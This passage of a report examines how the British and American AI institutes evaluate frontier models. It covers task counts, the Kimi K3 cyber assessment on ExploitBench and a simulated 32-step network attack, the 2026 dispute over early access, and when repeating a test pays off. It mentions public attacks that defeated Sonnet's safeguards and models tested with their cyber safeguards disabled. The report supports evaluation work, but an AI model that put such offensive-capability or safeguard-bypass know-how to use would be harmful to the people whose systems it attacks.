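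The number of tasks mainly limited the precision of the American institute's hacking scores, so more time to run them would have helped little. Running each of the 40 tasks 100 times instead of ten would have left the standard error of the average success rate at about 7 points. Halving it would have required 160 tasks, and writing and checking the extra ones takes months.

AISI also had too few hard hacking tasks. In December 2024, it had only two at expert level and none that would challenge a national government's hackers. With two more weeks, it could have learned more about why o1 failed the hard tasks it had, but it still couldn't have measured expert ability with any precision. AISI has since built harder tests. Of the 70 tasks it used to compare models in July 2026, 27 were at practitioner or expert level and only 18 were at the easiest level. In 2024, 29 of its 47 tasks were at the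 easiest level.

AISI planned to use expert sessions and uplift studies to assess the skills it didn't test, but an access window is rarely long enough for an uplift study.

AISI used one basic agent design for its hacking tests, did not specialize it for either model, and thought other designs might do better. Lack of time was part of the problem. Even if staff had prepared several designs beforehand, o1's faults would probably have left them time to adapt only one or two.

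The limit of 100 messages per attempt in the US hacking tests may also have hidden some of o1's ability, because o1 kept solving more tasks as it used more messages, after the other models had mostly leveled off. The cap was still reasonable in 2024, when longer attempts rarely changed results because many models got stuck early, according to the AI Security Institute.

### How critics and the institutes read the results

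The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found the Sonnet results alarming. It argued that Sonnet's skill with DNA and protein sequences could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen, and that this skill and weak safeguards, which public attacks could defeat, made a terrible combination. It wrote that a product in any other industry would face a recall if it failed key safety tests. It called on Congress to formally authorize the US institute.

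The group's reading of the safeguard results is fair, but its biology argument goes further than the evidence because it leaves out the three areas where Sonnet scored well below human experts. Skill at routine sequence questions is also very different from the ability to design a pathogen, an ability the US institute had not tested. The group was right that short tests probably missed some ways around the safeguards, and the institutes expected users to find more.

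The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about AISI's earlier test of the old Sonnet, made a related criticism. It inferred that AISI had received only the shallowest access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. Testers with such access could miss dangerous abilities that users later find, because users have more time and better techniques. The inference rests on Anthropic's silence, so it is weak evidence about what access AISI had. But the general argument fits the joint reports, which both predict that users will find ways to get more out of the models.

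Other critics object that every institute uses different methods. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic complained about the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes. Some people conclude that such tests can't show whether a model is safe. Different methods can cause confusion, as the opposite rankings of o1 and Sonnet did. But if both institutes had run only the American suite, they would have agreed that o1 led and had no sign that its lead might depend on the choice of tasks. Sharing a core of tasks and keeping some separate would make results comparable without losing that check.

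The institutes described the findings from both exercises as preliminary and the methods as in line with current best practices. They did not claim that either model was safe or fit for release. Ilott and Leung made bolder claims, calling AISI world leading and saying it could run several testing exercises at once, "quickly and rigorously".

The two institutes ran thousands of attempts in a short time, repaired a faulty agent and found serious weaknesses in Sonnet's safeguards. They also disclosed many of their own errors. But small task sets and changing rules made the rankings unreliable, and the December report contradicts itself on one of its main results. In November the institutes said they planned more extensive tests after release, as their agreements with the companies allowed.

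## How institutes in different countries divide and share the work

An institute that can't test every model in depth may be able to get some results from a counterpart abroad. The capacity this adds depends on what the two share. In 2024 the British and American institutes ran separate tests of the same models and compared the results. Institutes can also share software and tasks, divide the subjects between them, or divide the models, with each accepting the other's results for the models it skips.

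The table compares these arrangements for two copies of the imaginary institute from earlier sections. Each has 176 team-weeks a year and is responsible for the same 20 models. Testing all 20 models takes 160 team-weeks, and the example adds 40 for building and updating tests.

| Arrangement | Testing, in team-weeks per institute | Building tests, in team-weeks | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, results compared | 160 | 40 | 1.14 |
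| Shared software and tasks | 160 | 20 | 1.02 |
| Subjects divided | 80 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Models divided | 80 | 40 | 0.68 |

Sharing tools saves two institutes some work but leaves both overloaded. They save far more work when one skips a test because the other has already run it. This requires each institute to trust the other's methods and see its results, and developers to give their models to whichever institute is running the test.

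Dividing the subjects would also take time to help, because the load of 0.57 is an average across teams. If one institute took over cyber and safeguards for both countries, its cyber team would still have 50 weeks of work a year and 44 weeks to do it in, while its biologists would have no work. The institute would first have to replace some biologists with cyber specialists.

### Kimi K3 in seven days

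The British and American institutes came close to dividing the work in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish its weights (the model's parameters) by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, after the model's public deployment but four days before the planned release of the weights. Once the weights were public, Moonshot would no longer be able to withdraw the model.

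The assessment credits both institutes with all of the testing, but AISI may have run one of the two tests and the US institute the other. The first test, The Last Ones, is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The second is a public benchmark called ExploitBench. Its charts credit the US institute, as does a chart that combines results using a method from earlier reports. Neither institute has confirmed that they divided the work this way.

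Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a known weakness and must turn it into a working attack. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades progress across 16 abilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses. The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

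| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

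Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models and ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average step reached is a better guide, although TechInformed notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 may represent much less than half the work. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through.

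Kimi K3 might have completed the network attack more often with a higher token limit. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI has found in other tests that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. The American models might also have completed it more often, so the limit could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it was.

The comparison also understates how useful Kimi K3 could be to an ordinary attacker. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

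UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. They ran only a small selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. Secrecy may have been a concern, since whoever runs a model's servers can read any private task that testers send to it. The US estimate of a model's overall cyber ability normally combines several benchmarks, but the one for Kimi K3 used only ExploitBench, which widened its margin of error.

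AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once the weights were public. Moonshot released them, but AISI's blog listed no follow-up by late October. The pause in AISI's highest-risk cyber tests may explain this, because it began just after the planned release date and lasted about two months.

### Speed and coverage

Earlier American tests of Chinese models took longer but covered more. Working alone, the US institute, then called CAISI, tested an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It published the results on December 12, which was 36 days after the model's release. It used eight benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, and also measured political censorship in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it solved 40 percent of one set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

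The US institute has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The Kimi K3 assessment includes scores for GLM-5.2, so the two institutes had at least some results for it within 37 days of its release.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 in only seven days, but they ran two tests in a single subject. The smaller scope may explain more of the speed than their cooperation does. Both tests also existed already, and the institutes had scores from other models for comparison.

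### The international network

Most countries with an AI institute cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The UK coordinates the network in 2026.

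The network also runs joint testing exercises. The second dealt with how to test models in different languages, according to Japan AISI's notice *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*. The third, which the network announced in July 2025, was about agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The full account, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), names participants from all ten members except the United States.

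The participants divided the third exercise into two parts. One tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and examined results in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The other tested cyber abilities.

The purpose was to find better shared ways to test agents, so the lessons mainly concern methods. The cyber part includes separate analyses of differently worded prompts and of bugs in virtual machines, the simulated computers that agents work on. Both can change a score even when the model stays the same. If two institutes run a test with different prompts, or one institute's virtual machines have a bug that the other's lack, they may disagree about a model for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

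Institutes spend staff time on an exercise like this in the hope of making later results easier to share. It doesn't reduce the number of models each institute has to test.

### What the members agreed on in Seoul

Members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as the network completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance is for outside evaluators, including private firms. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreement among the institutes should make results easier to compare.

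The most useful rule for sharing work is to score every model's answers in the same way, even if testers obtain them differently. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to use the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts and settings if they want to know the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Testers should record every change and its effect so that a second institute can tell whether a high score came from a better model or from more work on the prompts.

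Under the guidance, evaluators should also check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance leaves open whether using a version of a test that needs less computing counts as good practice, a question small institutes face with every new model.

The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, and it doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, expert assessments, tests of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies. The members have therefore agreed on the part of testing that needs the least expert time, and shared rules for the rest would probably save them more time. They plan to work on agent testing next.

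### What smaller institutes contribute

Smaller institutes can improve test coverage, especially across languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili or Korean, and British or American teams would struggle to hire people who can judge the answers in every language. Institutes in Kenya and South Korea can more easily find Kiswahili and Korean speakers to do this.

They also contribute to testing methods. For the Seoul meeting, the Singaporean institute wrote about testing complete AI systems in realistic settings, where a model's tools and surroundings affect what it does. The French institute, INESIA, wrote about testing when time, computing, access and expertise are limited. It advised testers to first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show a signal. This approach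 is close to AISI's triage system and has the same weakness. Australia's institute contributed to the network's guidance, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

These contributions don't give smaller institutes access to unreleased models. AISI's 2024 agreement with its American counterpart covered joint tests, shared access to models and staff exchanges. AISI says its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers good practice and research findings. A small institute can most easily take over some of the testing with open-weight models, which it can test without an agreement.

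Computing power can be an obstacle to testing large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 20 chips with 141 gigabytes each, and processing text would take more. One institute could host a model of this size and let the others connect to it, which would also keep the institutes' private test tasks off the developer's servers.

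### Secrecy and different priorities

Institutes can't share everything. For the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as data on dangerous weapons and hacking, and methods of defeating safeguards. Testers also have to keep some tasks out of developers' training data, and each extra institute that receives a secret task makes a leak more likely. Institutes are therefore often least willing to share the tasks that would save a partner the most work, such as hard private hacking challenges.

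Governments also want different things from their institutes. AISI's remit excludes freedom of speech, while the US institute looks for political influence in foreign models. The US institute found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7 percent when they were in English. AISI could not easily take over that work or use the result.

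The US institute, CAISI, also has a diplomatic role. NIST says its duties include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. In February 2026, CAISI said it would continue to advocate for US interests in the network's discussions. It also hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and the network's guidance builds on a NIST document about automated tests.

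### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the American government restricted early access to models, one of the most valuable things the British and American institutes had agreed to share. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI early in the month, but that AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3.

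On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarizes the accounts that each side gave:

- **The White House.** A senior official said that the US wanted to make its own systems secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that the request followed a standing policy.
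- **Anthropic.** The company declined to comment on the request. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it had said that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad.
- **OpenAI.** The company declined to comment.
- **The UK.** A British official confirmed the Politico story, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Earlier in the month the Cabinet Office had said only that AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

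The White House had a reasonable security argument. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses could find them in government systems, so officials might want time to fix those systems before more people can use the model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) links the request to growing concern about the cyber risks of more capable models. AISI's accident with live internet access in July could have been another reason for caution, though the official didn't cite it.

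The claim about a standing policy is less convincing, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. US agencies may have finished with that model first, or the policy may not have applied to every company.

The order of testing affects how much time each institute gets. If a developer allows 20 working days before release and US agencies take the first 15, AISI gets five. If both start on the first day, each gets 20. The developer would have to support two teams at once, but neither institute would need more staff. Losing those days to sequential testing would matter less if AISI received the American results, but the official did not offer them in the published remarks.

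The White House reversed its request in October. The Telegraph reported the change on October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the decision also restored access to Google DeepMind's models and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

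The next day Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. For Anthropic's strongest model it lasted at least five weeks, because Mythos 5.1 came out in the first days of September.

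Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in November that UK AISI could no longer take early access for granted. For the Zero Energy results it published on December 1, AISI had versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was still giving it special access. But the summary in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, 2026) gives no test dates, so it doesn't show whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

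### When a second test is worth the time

When two institutes test the same model, one may catch what the other missed, or the second test may waste scarce time. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time. If two institutes test the same model independently, both will miss the ability 4 percent of the time, so the second test raises the chance of finding it from 80 to 96 percent. If the second institute instead tests a model that nobody else has examined, it raises the chance of finding such an ability in that model from zero to 80 percent.

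By this measure, testing a new model is worth five times as much as repeating a test, if both models are equally likely to have a dangerous ability. Repeating tests is therefore a poor use of time while important models go untested. It becomes the better choice when the tested model is more than five times as likely as the untested one to have a dangerous ability, for instance because the first test produced worrying results.

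The two tests also have to be independent. If the institutes use the same tasks, prompts and scaffold, they are likely to miss the same abilities. In the extreme case, the chance of missing the danger would stay at 20 percent, and the second test would add only false confidence. Several national institutes already use AISI's Inspect framework, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, so a fault in it could affect all of them. Institutes that share the software for running and recording tests can still reduce the risk of missing the same abilities by writing their own prompts and scaffolds.

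The cost of repeating a test depends on the kind of test. AISI reports that its simulated network attack cost about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Another institute with a copy of the network could therefore repeat ten attempts for about $850 plus staff time. Expert sessions cost far more to repeat, but a second team could add more information because findings vary more between specialists.

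Duplication also protects an institute if its partner can no longer help. If AISI had left cyber testing to the Americans, it would have depended in 2026 on a partner whose government was restricting its access to new models and whose publications had reportedly stopped. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared after the reported halt in June, so some results were still published. But an institute that has given up its cyber team can't rebuild it in the few days before a model's release.
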